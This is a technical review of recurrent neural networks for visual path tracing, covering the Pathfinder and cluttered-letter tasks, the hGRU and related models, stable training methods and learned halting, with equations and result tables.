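Mollard and colleagues used labelled patches to train their network where activity may spread before it traced any curves. Eight years earlier, Linsley and colleagues had trained a network with a single recurrent layer to link dashes, using only yes-or-no answers to Pathfinder images. It solved the task at all three path lengths they tried, while most of the feedforward networks they trained for comparison failed on the longest paths. A few much larger feedforward networks succeeded, so the comparison is evidence that recurrence solves Pathfinder with few parameters.

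### Building the images

Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million images, with long paths of 6, 9 or 14 dashes, and kept 100,000 images of each set for testing. (Later benchmarks used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.) Every image contains 150 dashes, and a distractor path has a third as many dashes as a long path. Images with 6-dash paths therefore have 69 distractors of two dashes, and those with 9-dash paths have 44 distractors of three. Because the distractors lengthen along with the paths, a drop in accuracy from one set to the next is not due to path length alone.

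To draw an image, the generator places an invisible circle at random and runs a line through its centre at a random angle. The two long paths start where the line crosses the circle. The generator then extends them in alternation, one dash at a time, so that neither path restricts the shape of the other. It chooses the change of direction Δθ between one dash and the next with a probability proportional to

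max(cos(c × Δθ), 0).

A larger c gives straighter paths. With c = 2, every turn is less than 45 degrees. The generator rejects any dash that would come too close to another, so paths never touch or cross. Finally, it adds the two white circles, whose positions determine whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

A rough calculation shows why memorising shapes works only for short paths. If each joint allowed five distinguishable angles, a 6-dash path could take 5⁵ = 3,125 shapes and a 14-dash path 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. The 900,000 training images could include every short shape many times, but only a tiny fraction of the long ones.

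### Inhibition, then excitation

Linsley and colleagues called their recurrent layer the horizontal gated recurrent unit, or hGRU. They based it on a model of the visual cortex that Mély, Linsley and Serre had built to explain visual illusions. They converted the model's continuous equations into timesteps and learned its constants through training. They also added gates from a standard recurrent network called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). These gates are learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes.

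The first layer is an ordinary convolution with 25 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, nearly all initialized as edge detectors. Its output X has 25 channels, or 25 numbers per pixel, and stays fixed while the hGRU updates a map H of the same size at every timestep. The hGRU passes information between pixels only through a kernel W, which is 15 pixels wide and connects every channel with every other.

Each timestep has two stages. In the inhibition stage, signals from neighbouring units reduce a unit's response to the image:

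C = W ∗ (G × H)

A = tanh(X − C × (αH + μ))

W ∗ applies the kernel around every pixel, G is a gate that depends on H, and tanh squeezes its input to between −1 and 1. The μ term subtracts the same amount regardless of the unit's own activity, while the α term subtracts more from a unit that is already active.

In the excitation stage, the neighbours' signals can raise the unit's activity:

D = W ∗ A

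B = tanh(κA + βD + ωAD)

new H = η × ((1 − M) × H + M × B)

The gate M depends on A and controls how much of the old state to replace with the new value B. The factor η rescales activity at each timestep, which helps keep training stable. Training sets the kernel and all the parameters written as Greek letters.

The product ωAD is well suited to following a path. If ω is 1, a dash gives A = 0.5 and active neighbours give D = 0.8, the term adds 0.4. On empty background, where A is near 0, it adds almost nothing, however active the neighbours are. Activity can therefore spread from one dash to the next without filling the space between them. The simpler term βD does not depend on A, so it can also add activity on empty background.

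"Inhibition" and "excitation" are the stages' intended roles, but the equations don't enforce them because the learned weights can be positive or negative. Both stages also share one kernel, which a NeurIPS reviewer found odd in the published reviews of the paper. Linsley and colleagues tested a version with separate kernels that held each stage to its role, and it also solved Pathfinder. *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020) later described the hGRU as having an independent kernel for each stage.

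### Which networks solved the task

For most comparisons, Linsley and colleagues kept the input layer and the readout fixed and swapped only the layers between them. The readout reduces the final map to two channels, one for "yes" and one for "no", and takes the largest value of each over the whole image. The answer depends only on these two numbers, so the layers before the readout have to link the path's segments.

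The hGRU with 8 timesteps was almost perfect at every length, while the versions with 6 or 4 timesteps solved only the shorter paths.

Fifteen small feedforward networks did worse. They comprised five designs, each built with 1, 3 and 5 layers. Three designs differed in kernel width, at 10, 15 or 20 pixels. Another used dilation, spacing the weights of its first kernel two pixels apart to cover a wider area. The last added a non-local operation, which lets every position use information from every other, much as self-attention does.

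The one-layer networks did best on 6-dash paths and were at chance on 9-dash and 14-dash paths. Three layers were enough for 9 dashes, except with the narrowest kernels, but helped little with 14. Among the five-layer networks, only the one with 20-pixel kernels came close to solving the 14-dash task, and it learned slowly. Neither dilation nor the non-local operation noticeably changed this pattern.

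Linsley and colleagues then trained standard large networks for four passes through the images instead of two. The 152-layer residual network solved the whole challenge, as did three networks designed to label every pixel of an image: a fully convolutional network, a U-Net and a SegNet. These three shrink the image through a stack of convolutions and then enlarge the result.

| Network | Parameters relative to the hGRU | Paths of 14 dashes |
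|---|---|---|
| hGRU, 8 timesteps | 1 | Solved |
| Fifteen small feedforward networks | 1 to 10 | One came close |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | Solved |
| U-Net | Over 350 | Solved |
| SegNet | 400 | Solved |
| Residual network, 152 layers | Nearly 1,000 | Solved |

### How far each network reaches

Differences in reach could explain part of this pattern. Linsley and colleagues describe no pooling or other shrinking of the map before the readout in the small networks, so the receptive-field formula 1 + L(k − 1) applies directly. It gives these widths in pixels:

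| Kernel width | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 46 |
| 15 | 15 | 43 | 71 |
| 20 | 20 | 58 | 96 |

The input filters add another 6 pixels to each reach listed in the table. Accuracy roughly increases with reach. On 9 dashes, the three-layer networks that reached 43 and 58 pixels succeeded, and the one that reached 28 did not. On 14 dashes, only the network with the widest reach came close to succeeding.

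The hGRU reaches much farther for its size. Each timestep applies the kernel twice, and each application can carry information 7 pixels in every direction, so the reach grows by up to 14 pixels a side. The first timestep adds only 7, because H starts out random and holds no information about the image. After T timesteps, the receptive field is 28T − 13 pixels wide, which gives 99 pixels after 4 timesteps, 155 after 6 and 211 after 8, again not counting the input filters. The image is 150 pixels wide, so a unit at the centre can receive information from all of it after 6 timesteps.

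Reach alone does not explain these results. The non-local operation gave even one-layer networks access to the entire image but did not help. The 18-layer residual network also failed, although repeated downsampling makes its receptive fields 435 pixels wide in its standard design. The hGRU needed six timesteps to solve 9-dash paths, even though four timesteps reach 99 pixels and a feedforward network with a reach of 43 pixels could solve the same paths. Probably the learned signal moves more slowly than the maximum of 14 pixels per timestep, or the hGRU uses some timesteps to suppress distractors.

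Later work on mazes separated the effect of receptive field size from that of the number of processing steps more directly. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), residual networks 8 to 44 layers deep had to mark the route through a maze. Some repeated a single block of layers while others stacked different blocks, and accuracy depended on depth in much the same way for both. Dilated filters, which widen the receptive field without adding layers, improved accuracy but left the relation between recurrence and depth unchanged. Extra steps therefore helped beyond widening the receptive field.

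### Fewer parameters, more arithmetic

The hGRU has few parameters because it reuses them at every timestep. Its kernel has 15 × 15 × 25 × 25 = 140,625 entries. A symmetry constraint makes the weights between any two channels equal in both directions, which leaves 73,125 values to learn.

Reusing the kernel saves no computation. Applying it twice in each of 8 timesteps takes 2.25 million multiplications per pixel, while a five-layer feedforward network with kernels of the same width and 16 channels in every layer would need about a seventh as many. A small parameter count is relevant to how compactly a network can represent the solution, or how a brain with a limited number of visual areas might do so, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the network needs.

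The comparison of parameter counts also drew an objection from a reviewer of Linsley and colleagues' paper. The large networks were designed for photographs and have many more channels than images of white dashes on black are likely to need. Versions with fewer channels might solve Pathfinder just as well, in which case the ratio of nearly 1,000 would mostly reflect unused capacity.

Linsley and colleagues responded by training versions of the 152-layer residual network and the U-Net with a half, a fifth and a tenth of their parameters. All the reduced residual networks solved the task for paths of 6 and 9 dashes but failed for 14. The U-Net still solved 14-dash paths with a fifth of its parameters and began to struggle only with a tenth. The objection was therefore partly right, since the smallest feedforward network that solved all three path lengths still had about 70 times as many parameters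 as the hGRU, but not 1,000 times as many.

The two kinds of network differ less clearly in how fast they learn. The researchers measured learning speed as the average test accuracy over all of training, checked after every 1,000 batches of 32 images. The full U-Net came close to the hGRU on this measure, while the 152-layer network learned 14-dash paths more slowly.

Another reviewer remained unconvinced because the comparison lacked a two-dimensional recurrent network. This older design processes the image pixel by pixel, computing each pixel's state from those of its neighbours, so information can travel a long way in one sweep. A fellow reviewer replied that the GRU in the comparison did essentially the same. But that GRU updated all positions at once for 8 timesteps, and in each timestep information could move only as far as the kernel reached. A two-dimensional network would have been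 a fair extra test of whether Pathfinder needs the hGRU in particular or can be solved by an older form of recurrence.

### What the ablations and learned kernels show

Linsley and colleagues trained versions of the hGRU with some parts removed. Removing either the linear horizontal interactions (which add a neighbour's signal) or the quadratic ones (which multiply it by the unit's own activity) made the network perform worse than the full version. An ordinary GRU with the same kernel width and 8 timesteps also performed worse. Because the hGRU applies two convolutions per timestep, the researchers also tested a GRU with two convolutional layers. It did better than the first GRU on paths of 6 dashes but did not solve the task with 9 or 14. They concluded that the separate inhibition and excitation stages are critical.

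The evidence for the quadratic terms is weaker. One reviewer pointed out that the network did only marginally worse without them, so the result doesn't show that they are necessary. They may help keep activity on the dashes, as in the worked example above, but training evidently found a solution that worked nearly as well without them.

To see which connections the network had learned, the researchers rotated the kernels to align the preferred orientations of their input filters, then extracted the patterns that accounted for most of the variation between kernels. In one pattern, units excited nearby units and inhibited distant ones. Another resembled the association field of Field and colleagues, with excitation between aligned edges and inhibition between edges at right angles.

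The patterns were much cleaner in a second hGRU, trained to find contours in photographs. The researchers suggest that Pathfinder can be solved almost entirely from the alignment of neighbouring dashes, while photographs require a richer set of measurements. The clearest match with the visual cortex comes from a network that never learned to trace, so that match cannot explain how the first hGRU solved Pathfinder.

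The photograph-trained hGRU was also tested on detecting a straight contour in a field of randomly oriented dashes, after further training on each of five spacings between dashes. Its accuracy fell as the gaps widened, as human performance had in an earlier experiment, though the network was more accurate overall. This similarity is weak evidence about path tracing because the human data came from two participants and the task was detection.

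### V1Net and a second task

Two years later, Veerabadran and de Sa (2020), in *Learning compact generalizable neural representations supporting perceptual grouping*, tested a different recurrent layer and added a new task. Veerabadran had also worked on the hGRU. Their layer, V1Net, drops the hGRU's symmetry rule and uses three separate kernels. One excites over 15 pixels, one inhibits over 7, and one adjusts the strength of the response over 7. If E, I and S are the outputs of these kernels and g is the input that the layer computes from the image and its previous state, the candidate for the new state is

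S × (g + E) − I.

The layer runs for 5 timesteps. To save parameters, it learns one spatial pattern per channel and mixes the channels in a separate operation.

The new task, MarkedLong, uses images 256 pixels wide. A path starts in each quarter of the image. One of the four paths has 18 dashes, and the others have 12. One dash is red, and the task is to classify whether it belongs to the long path. The background contains one to four distractors of 6 dashes each, and paths may cross. Veerabadran and de Sa drew 200,000 images and flipped them to produce a dataset of 800,000.

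A network has to connect the red dash with the rest of its path and judge how long that path is. But local evidence is more useful here than in Pathfinder. The red dash is at an end of its path in 2 of 12 cases when the path is short, but only 2 of 18 when it is long. A network that answered "short" whenever it saw a red end, and "long" otherwise, would be right about 53% of the time. If it could also see three dashes on either side of the red one, it could reach 58%. Above-chance accuracy on MarkedLong therefore does not prove that a network follows the whole path.

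Veerabadran and de Sa compared 15 networks on MarkedLong and on Pathfinder with 9-dash paths. V1Net reached nearly perfect accuracy on both, as did three standard networks (VGG-16 and residual networks with 18 and 50 layers) with about a thousand times as many parameters. The researchers write that V1Net beat all eleven smaller networks on both tasks, but in their detailed results, a plain seven-layer convolutional network matched it on Pathfinder. A one-layer GRU also matched its accuracy on both tasks, though the GRU learned more slowly.

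The result for the seven-layer network agrees with the reach calculation. Its first layer halves the map, so each of the five 5-pixel kernels that follow adds 8 pixels, bringing the total reach to about 48 pixels. A shallower version with a reach of about 32 pixels fell short. In the 2018 comparison, a reach of 49 pixels, including the input filters, was enough for 9 dashes, but 34 pixels was not. But the GRU result conflicts with the 2018 ablation, in which even a two-layer GRU could not solve 9 dashes. The later GRU succeeded without separate inhibition and excitation stages.

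To test whether learning one task helped with the other, the researchers trained each network on MarkedLong, froze its convolutional weights, and then retrained only the output layers and the normalization settings (which rescale activity) on Pathfinder. About half the networks did well, including V1Net, the three large networks and the deep networks with dilated filters. None of the plain convolutional networks did, although most of them had learned MarkedLong. They may have relied on cues such as nearby path ends, which don't help in Pathfinder.

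Maps of V1Net's activity on a few example images suggest that it traces paths. In one channel, activity started at the red dash and grew along its path. In another, all paths were active at first, but by the last timesteps only the marked path and the longest one stood out. In one example, two paths crossed, and V1Net grouped parts of them together before separating them.

### Retraining the same architectures

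Several of the 2018 results changed when researchers trained the same architectures under different conditions. In the retest by Kim and colleagues, the 50-layer residual network, which had failed in 2018, succeeded, but the U-Net, one of the best feedforward networks in 2018, struggled on the harder sets. The number of images and the training schedule therefore partly determine which feedforward networks fail on Pathfinder.

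The hGRU was also hard to train. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues trained it on a mixture of paths with 9, 14 and 18 dashes, and it learned the task from only one of three random starting points. Linsley and colleagues had trained each network five times and reported the best run, so such failures could not show up in their accuracy figures. A difference in implementation may partly explain the failures, although Veerabadran knew the original design well.

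In the same study, a convolutional GRU learned to solve Pathfinder only when the researchers normalized its activity at each timestep. This normalization may be the main reason GRUs succeeded after failing in 2018. LocRNN, a new layer with two populations of units, also learned the task. One population is modelled on excitatory cells and the other on inhibitory cells, but forcing the weights to have the signs that match these cell types made training less stable.

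Recurrence alone was not enough to solve Pathfinder, since a residual network that repeated one block of layers, without gates, failed even though it had as many parameters as the recurrent networks that succeeded. It also failed to solve any mazes, which similar networks had learned to do in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, so its failure on Pathfinder may again be due to its training.

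## Horizontal and top-down connections compared on cluttered letters

The hGRU and V1Net solved Pathfinder with horizontal connections but no top-down ones. Kim and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of connection suit different kinds of grouping. They paired Pathfinder, where the paths have no fixed shape, with a new task made from letters, whose shapes a network can learn.

### Two markers on overlapping letters

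In the new cluttered ABC (cABC) task, two white letters lie close together on a black background and often overlap. Two white markers are either on the same letter or on different letters, and the network must decide which.

Good continuation is a poor guide to which strokes belong together in cluttered letters. If the foot of an L runs into the crossbar of a T at the same height, good continuation would join the two strokes and split the L at its corner. Someone who recognises both letters avoids both mistakes. In Pathfinder, by contrast, each dash reliably leads smoothly to the next.

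To stop networks from recognising a letter by some small detail, Kim and colleagues chose two plain fonts with uniform strokes, warped each letter and redrew it in blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. They then made three levels of difficulty. Harder sets had to contain more varied pairs of letters, but without more distortion of any single letter. The researchers therefore rotated each letter by the sum of two random angles, one shared by both letters and one of its own:

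rotation of letter i = φ_shared + φ_i.

In the easy set, the shared angle has a standard deviation of 30 degrees and the letters have no angle of their own, so both letters tilt the same way. In the hard set, there is no shared angle, and each letter's own angle has a standard deviation of 30 degrees. In the intermediate set, the shared and individual angles each have a standard deviation of about 21 degrees. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is again 30 degrees. Size and slant follow the same scheme.

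Letter positions also vary more in the harder sets. The letters sit on an invisible circle, whose size varies more in the hard set than in the easy one. They are nearly opposite each other in the easy set but sometimes only 70 degrees apart in the hard set. Based on the published ranges, the letters' centres are about 15% closer on average in the hard set, and the minimum distance between them is about a third of the minimum in the easy set. Hard images therefore probably contain more overlap as well as more variety, and either could lower accuracy.

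### One network with parts removed

The full network begins with two convolutional layers. Their output goes to a recurrent layer with horizontal connections 15 pixels wide, a successor of the hGRU called the feedback gated recurrent unit, or fGRU. Six more convolutional layers then shrink the map to an eighth of its width, and further layers enlarge it again. A top-down module merges the enlarged map T with the map H from the recurrent layer:

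new H = (1 − g) × F(H, T) + g × H.

F is the module's candidate value for a unit's activity, and g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. When g is 0.5, a unit with an activity of 0.4 and a candidate value of 0.8 gets a new activity of 0.6. The module works on one position at a time, so any information from elsewhere in the image must reach it through T. The network repeats the loop for 8 timesteps and takes its answer from H.

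Kim and colleagues made three reduced versions of their model. The top-down-only version has horizontal kernels 1 pixel wide, which cannot carry information sideways. The horizontal-only version lacks the top-down module. The feedforward version lacks both kinds of connection and runs for a single timestep. Kim and colleagues call these changes lesions, but they made them before training.

### Opposite strengths

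Kim and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in June 2019 and later revised it. In the first version, they trained the networks on 900,000 Pathfinder images or 45,000 letter images. Training lasted for 45,000 batches of 32 images on both tasks, so the networks saw each letter image 32 times but most Pathfinder images only once or twice. The researchers trained each network five times from different random weights. They show the accuracies only in graphs, but their account of the results gives this pattern:

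| Network | Pathfinder | Overlapping letters |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and top-down | Solved at every level | Solved at every level |
| Horizontal only | Solved, with little decline | Failed even on the easy set |
| Top-down only | Struggled as paths grew longer | Did well |
| Feedforward version | Struggled | Struggled |
| Residual networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers | Struggled | Struggled |
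| Large U-Net | Solved at every level | Solved at every level |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which losing one part impairs one ability and spares another, while losing a different part does the reverse. It is stronger evidence than a single failure because each network succeeds where the other fails, so neither task difficulty nor network size can explain the results. If only the top-down-only network had failed, and only on Pathfinder, the reason might have been that Pathfinder was the harder task. If one network had done worse on both tasks, the reason might have been that it was too small.

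Kim and colleagues concluded that horizontal connections serve grouping by good continuation and top-down connections serve grouping by knowledge of objects. To check whether this depended on the fGRU, they also built networks with the standard GRU and with long short-term memory (LSTM), an older gated recurrent design. These networks had a harder task, in which they received an image with one marker and had to output only the marked path or letter. Their F1 scores combine the share of output pixels that were correct with the share of correct pixels that the network included in its output.

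| Recurrent unit | Pathfinder, horizontal only | Letters, top-down only |
|---|---|---|
| fGRU | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GRU | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.69 | 0.64 |

A score above 0.6 counted as success, and no network with the opposite kind of connection scored that high on either task. The dissociation therefore held for all three units, but two of the successes on letters barely passed the cutoff. A network that scored 0.59 would have counted as a failure, so some of the differences could be small.

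Maps of the fGRU networks' activity on this task fit the proposed roles of horizontal and top-down connections. In the horizontal-only network, activity spread along the marked path from one end to the other. In the top-down-only network, activity on the marked letter increased over the timesteps while activity on the other letter fell.

Two control versions of the letter task show that overlap makes it hard. The letters never touched in one version and differed in brightness in the other. No network's accuracy fell noticeably with difficulty on either version, so the size or style of the letters cannot explain the earlier failures. But these controls do not show that the top-down-only network uses knowledge of letters to solve the overlapping version. It might instead have learned general rules about strokes and junctions. Training it on half the alphabet and testing it on the other half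 would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What else the lesions removed

The horizontal-only network's answer comes from the first recurrent layer, so removing the top-down module also prevents the six deeper layers from contributing to the answer. The network may therefore have failed on letters because it had too few layers to recognise them. One-timestep versions of the recurrent networks struggled on both tasks, so a single pass through the deeper layers and back was not enough either. However, this result does not separate the effect of top-down connections from that of depth, because repeating the loop also multiplies the number of processing steps.

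The feedforward version is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They call it equivalent to a deep network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, but they also say that they disabled the same top-down module, which would cut off its deeper layers too. Its receptive fields would then be only 13 pixels wide, from two layers of 7-by-7 filters, and it could hardly have solved either task.

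The researchers also did not match the networks for size or computation, but plotted accuracy against the number of parameters. By the layer sizes they give, the horizontal kernels need 180,000 multiplications per pixel in each timestep, and the whole top-down loop needs less than a fifth of that. Too little computation therefore does not explain why the horizontal-only network failed on letters. It might explain why the top-down-only network failed on long paths, but so might coarse resolution. Limited reach is an unlikely cause, because units in that network's deepest layer already have receptive fields 56 pixels across on the first pass. But the layer has only one position for every 8 pixels, so neighbouring paths may blur together there. The growth-cone account predicts the same difficulty for large receptive fields that cover two curves at once.

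### Large feedforward networks and people

The large U-Net solved both tasks in the first version of the paper without repeating any step, so neither kind of recurrence is necessary. Kim and colleagues reply that a U-Net passes information from its deep layers back to a detailed map, which makes it equivalent to a network with top-down feedback that runs for one timestep. That may explain why it beat the residual networks. But if a single pass through a feedforward network counts as top-down feedback, it is hard to find a feedforward network that could refute the claim. The equivalence also doesn't explain why the U-Net succeeded in one pass while their own one-timestep networks struggled, which is probably in part because the U-Net is much larger.

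In the revised paper, the 50-layer residual network solved Pathfinder after all, while the U-Net struggled. These results better support the claim that each kind of recurrent connection helps a small network learn a particular task.

The researchers used human errors to choose between two accurate networks. They recruited 648 people online, half for each task, and gave them 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to answer on Pathfinder and 0.8 to 1.6 seconds on letters. Participants' accuracy did not drop significantly with difficulty on either task. For each image in the hard sets, the researchers compared how often people were right with how strongly each network favoured the right answer.

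The full network matched people significantly better than the U-Net did on both letters and Pathfinder. So did the top-down-only network on letters and the horizontal-only network on Pathfinder. Differences in overall accuracy did not explain these results. They favour recurrence as a model of human vision, but they are weaker evidence for a division of labour between horizontal and top-down connections, because the significant differences were between recurrent networks and the U-Net, not between the two kinds of recurrent connection.

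### Evidence from other recognition tasks

If top-down connections supply knowledge of objects, they should also help networks recognise objects that are partly hidden or hard to see. The network in *Attentional Neural Network* (2014) fits this prediction. It needed top-down feedback to remove noise from images of digits, though one pass was enough. On MNIST-2, a harder set, repeated passes improved its performance.

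Other results fit less well. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks to name digits behind scattered debris. Tests on 10,000 images with 10 or 30 pieces of debris found no significant difference between a network with feedforward, horizontal and top-down connections and one without the top-down connections. Unlike Kim and colleagues' horizontal-only network, the network without top-down connections still used its deeper layers to reach an answer. This makes it more plausible that the loss of those layers contributed to the horizontal-only network's failure on cABC.

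Naming a digit is a different task from deciding which pixels belong to it. A deep layer can often classify a digit without encoding exactly where each stroke lies. In cABC, however, the network must match letters to the positions of two small markers. Top-down connections could help with this matching even if they don't help with naming.

*Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) added horizontal and top-down connections to VGG16 and tested it on noisy images. The version with both was the most accurate. Top-down connections alone did not help, although the task was object recognition. The paper suggests that top-down signals provide coarse context from a wide area, while horizontal connections supply precise local detail. If so, the two kinds of connection depend on each other, and comparing networks that have only one kind can underestimate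 what each contributes.

Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* compares several networks and finds that they implement top-down connections in distinct ways. In one, each layer sends an enlarged copy of its output to the layer just before it. Kim and colleagues' network instead carries information from its deepest layer back to its first recurrent layer. A null result with one design is therefore only weak evidence against the other.

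### Top-down connections in curve tracing

Kim and colleagues report no ablation after training, so their full network might use top-down connections on Pathfinder even though the horizontal-only network did well.

*A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* simulates visual areas V1, V2 and V4 to show how top-down connections could contribute to contour tracing. Without feedback from V4 to V2, the model no longer showed the effects of multiscale tracing that the growth-cone account predicts. Removing connections also changed how fast it traced. The model's top-down connections let the larger receptive fields of higher areas help with tracing, but they carry no knowledge of particular objects.

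In the network that Mollard and colleagues trained, horizontal and top-down connections also both spread the same label along a curve. The network therefore does not strictly reserve horizontal connections for curves and top-down connections for objects.

These findings are compatible with the horizontal-only network's success on Pathfinder. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed 8 timesteps, and a network that traces slowly scores as well as a fast one if it finishes in time. Top-down connections could therefore help a network trace long paths faster without changing the accuracies they measured.

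## Recurrent networks that run longer on longer paths

Kim and colleagues ran their recurrent networks for 8 timesteps on every image, regardless of path length. Running them for longer would help on longer paths only if the learned update still works beyond the number of steps used in training. Otherwise, a network that answers correctly at step 8 may answer incorrectly by step 40.

### Why training limits the number of steps

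Researchers usually train recurrent networks with backpropagation through time. The network runs for N steps, and the algorithm works backwards from the error to compute how much each weight contributed at every step. This requires storing the network's activity at all N steps, so memory use grows in proportion to N. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, an hGRU could run for only 6 steps before training filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

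An older method, recurrent backpropagation, needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. It assumes that the network settles into a steady state h*, which further updates leave unchanged:

h* = F(x, h*, w).

F is the update, x the input and w the weights. A small change in the weights then shifts the steady state by

∂h*/∂w = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w,

where I is the identity matrix and J is a table of how strongly each unit's next activity depends on each unit's current activity. The formula contains only the steady state, so the algorithm can discard all earlier steps.

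For example, consider a single unit with activity h and the update F = wh + x. If w = 0.5 and x = 1, its activity goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. At this steady state, J = ∂F/∂h = 0.5 and ∂F/∂w = 2, so the derivative of the steady state with respect to w is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. If w = 1.1, the activity grows forever, so the method can't be used because there is no steady state.

Both methods were tested on Pathfinder images with 14-dash paths. A white dot marked one path, and the network had to mark all of that path's pixels. The score was the number of pixels in both the network's path and the correct one, divided by the number in either. An hGRU trained with backpropagation through time for 6 steps scored 0.98. Trained with recurrent backpropagation, it scored 0.50 with 6 steps, 0.71 with 20 and 0.70 with 30. All three scores were lower than the 0.78 of a feedforward network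 with three times as many parameters.

Even the network that scored 0.98 had no useful steady state. It had traced the path by step 6, but the traced path degenerated when the network was run to step 40.

### Training towards a stable state

Functions such as tanh can make a network settle by keeping its activity within fixed bounds. A convolutional LSTM with such functions was more stable than the hGRU and scored slightly higher with recurrent backpropagation, at 0.73. With backpropagation through time, it scored 0.81, which was lower than the hGRU's score.

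The researchers instead added a penalty to the hGRU's training. For each unit, the penalty adds up the effects that a small change in its activity has on all units at the next step, and it discourages sums above 0.9. If every disturbance shrank to 0.9 of its size at each step, only about 1.5% would remain after 40 steps. The penalty applies only at the network's final state, so activity can still grow before then.

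Computing J in full would be impractical because, for a map of 150 by 150 pixels with 25 channels, it would have about 316 billion entries. Standard software can compute the sums without computing J. However, large positive and negative effects can cancel in a sum, so the penalty encourages stability but does not guarantee it.

Recurrent backpropagation with this penalty is called contractor recurrent back-propagation, or C-RBP. The table's last column gives the average distance between the network's state at the last training step and at step 40.

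| Training method | Steps in training | Score, 14 dashes | Later change in state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through time | 6 | 0.98 | 43.55 |
| Through time, with penalty | 6 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| C-RBP | 20 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

C-RBP used about half the memory of the other two methods, so it could run for many more steps. With 80 steps, it scored above 0.90 on paths of 14, 20 and 25 dashes, while networks trained with backpropagation through time did poorly on the longer two. This difference reflects the memory limit, which held backpropagation through time to 6 steps. A larger graphics card would have allowed more steps, but longer paths would run into the limit again.

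More recurrent steps can also replace wide kernels. An hGRU with 3-pixel-wide kernels, trained with C-RBP for 300 recurrent steps, did nearly as well on 14-dash paths as the original hGRU with 15-pixel-wide kernels.

Training on 14 dashes and testing on 20 and 25 is the better test of whether a network has learned a procedure. On this test, both networks with the penalty did better than the ordinary hGRU and a feedforward network. One of the two had trained through time for the same 6 steps as the ordinary hGRU, so its advantage came from the penalty, not from training over more steps.

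Extra steps helped much less on photographs. The researchers replaced four convolutional layers in a standard network with an hGRU and tested it on the COCO dataset, where the task was to assign every pixel to an object or a type of background. The standard network scored 39.4 on a combined quality measure. The recurrent version scored 41.5 when trained with 3 steps of backpropagation through time and 41.63 with 20 steps of C-RBP, a difference that could be chance variation between training runs. The C-RBP network did fill in objects gradually over its steps, although its training did not require this.

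### Learning when to stop

A network that can run for any number of steps still needs a rule for when to answer. Veerabadran and colleagues let networks learn one, adapting a method that Alex Graves had proposed in 2016 for sequences such as text. At each step, a small convolution computes a value at every position in the image, and the largest of these, squeezed to between 0 and 1, becomes the halting score p_t. The network stops at the first step t for which

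p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small constant. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, it stops at step 4. It then answers from a weighted sum of its states, using the halting scores as weights. An extra term in training rewards it for finishing early.

The researchers trained networks on paths of 9, 14 and 18 dashes and tested them on paths of 21 and 24. They also trained networks to mark the route through mazes of 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 cells and tested them on larger mazes. A maze counted as solved only if every pixel was right, so chance accuracy was zero.

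| Network | 21 dashes | 24 dashes | 19×19 mazes | 25×25 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, learned halting | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| Convolutional GRU, learned halting | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hGRU, same steps as in training | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| hGRU, stops when its state settles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 21.4% |
| Stable variant of the hGRU | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
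| 30-layer residual network | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The networks with learned halting did best, but their recurrent layers also differed from the others', so these figures don't show how much the halting rule contributed. The two hGRU rows with different stopping rules are easier to interpret. The hGRU did much better on mazes when it ran until its state changed little between steps, probably because this gave it more steps, but the same rule reduced it to chance on Pathfinder. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold for "little change" is unreliable, since a network's output can also be steady in the first few steps, before it has found anything.

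The stable variant's failure is hard to reconcile with C-RBP's success on longer paths. However, the stable variant had to give a yes-or-no answer instead of marking the path as C-RBP did, and the researchers found this whole family of networks difficult to train.

LocRNN usually stopped after 4 to 6 steps on 9-dash paths and took up to 9 steps on 24-dash paths. Its activity on one example image suggests that it traces from both circles and checks whether the traces meet. However, the networks had trained with up to 12 steps. On Pathfinder, they used more steps on harder images but stayed within that limit, so their success is not evidence that the update keeps working beyond 12 steps.

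*AdaLoop* (2026) applies adaptive stopping to vision-language models. It repeats the vision encoder up to three times and stops when the answer is stable. With Qwen2.5-VL, it averaged only slightly more repetitions on medium inputs (2.17) than on easy ones (2.11). When the encoder ran more than the three times used in training, two of three variants roughly kept their accuracy and the third lost more.

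### Response times from uncertainty

People take longer to trace longer curves, so a network that traces them the same way should also take longer. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) derived a response time from how a network's uncertainty changes as it runs. They trained hGRUs with C-RBP, mostly for 40 steps, without human response times.

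For a yes-or-no task, the network outputs two numbers, α_yes and α_no, which measure the evidence for each answer. Its uncertainty at time t is

u(t) = 2 / (α_yes + α_no).

With no evidence, both numbers are 1 and the uncertainty is 1. If α_yes rises to 9, the uncertainty falls to 0.2. The response-time measure is the area under the uncertainty curve over the whole run. If the uncertainty drops from 1 to 0.2 after 5 of 40 steps, the area is 5 × 1 + 35 × 0.2 = 12. If it drops after 20 steps, the area is 24.

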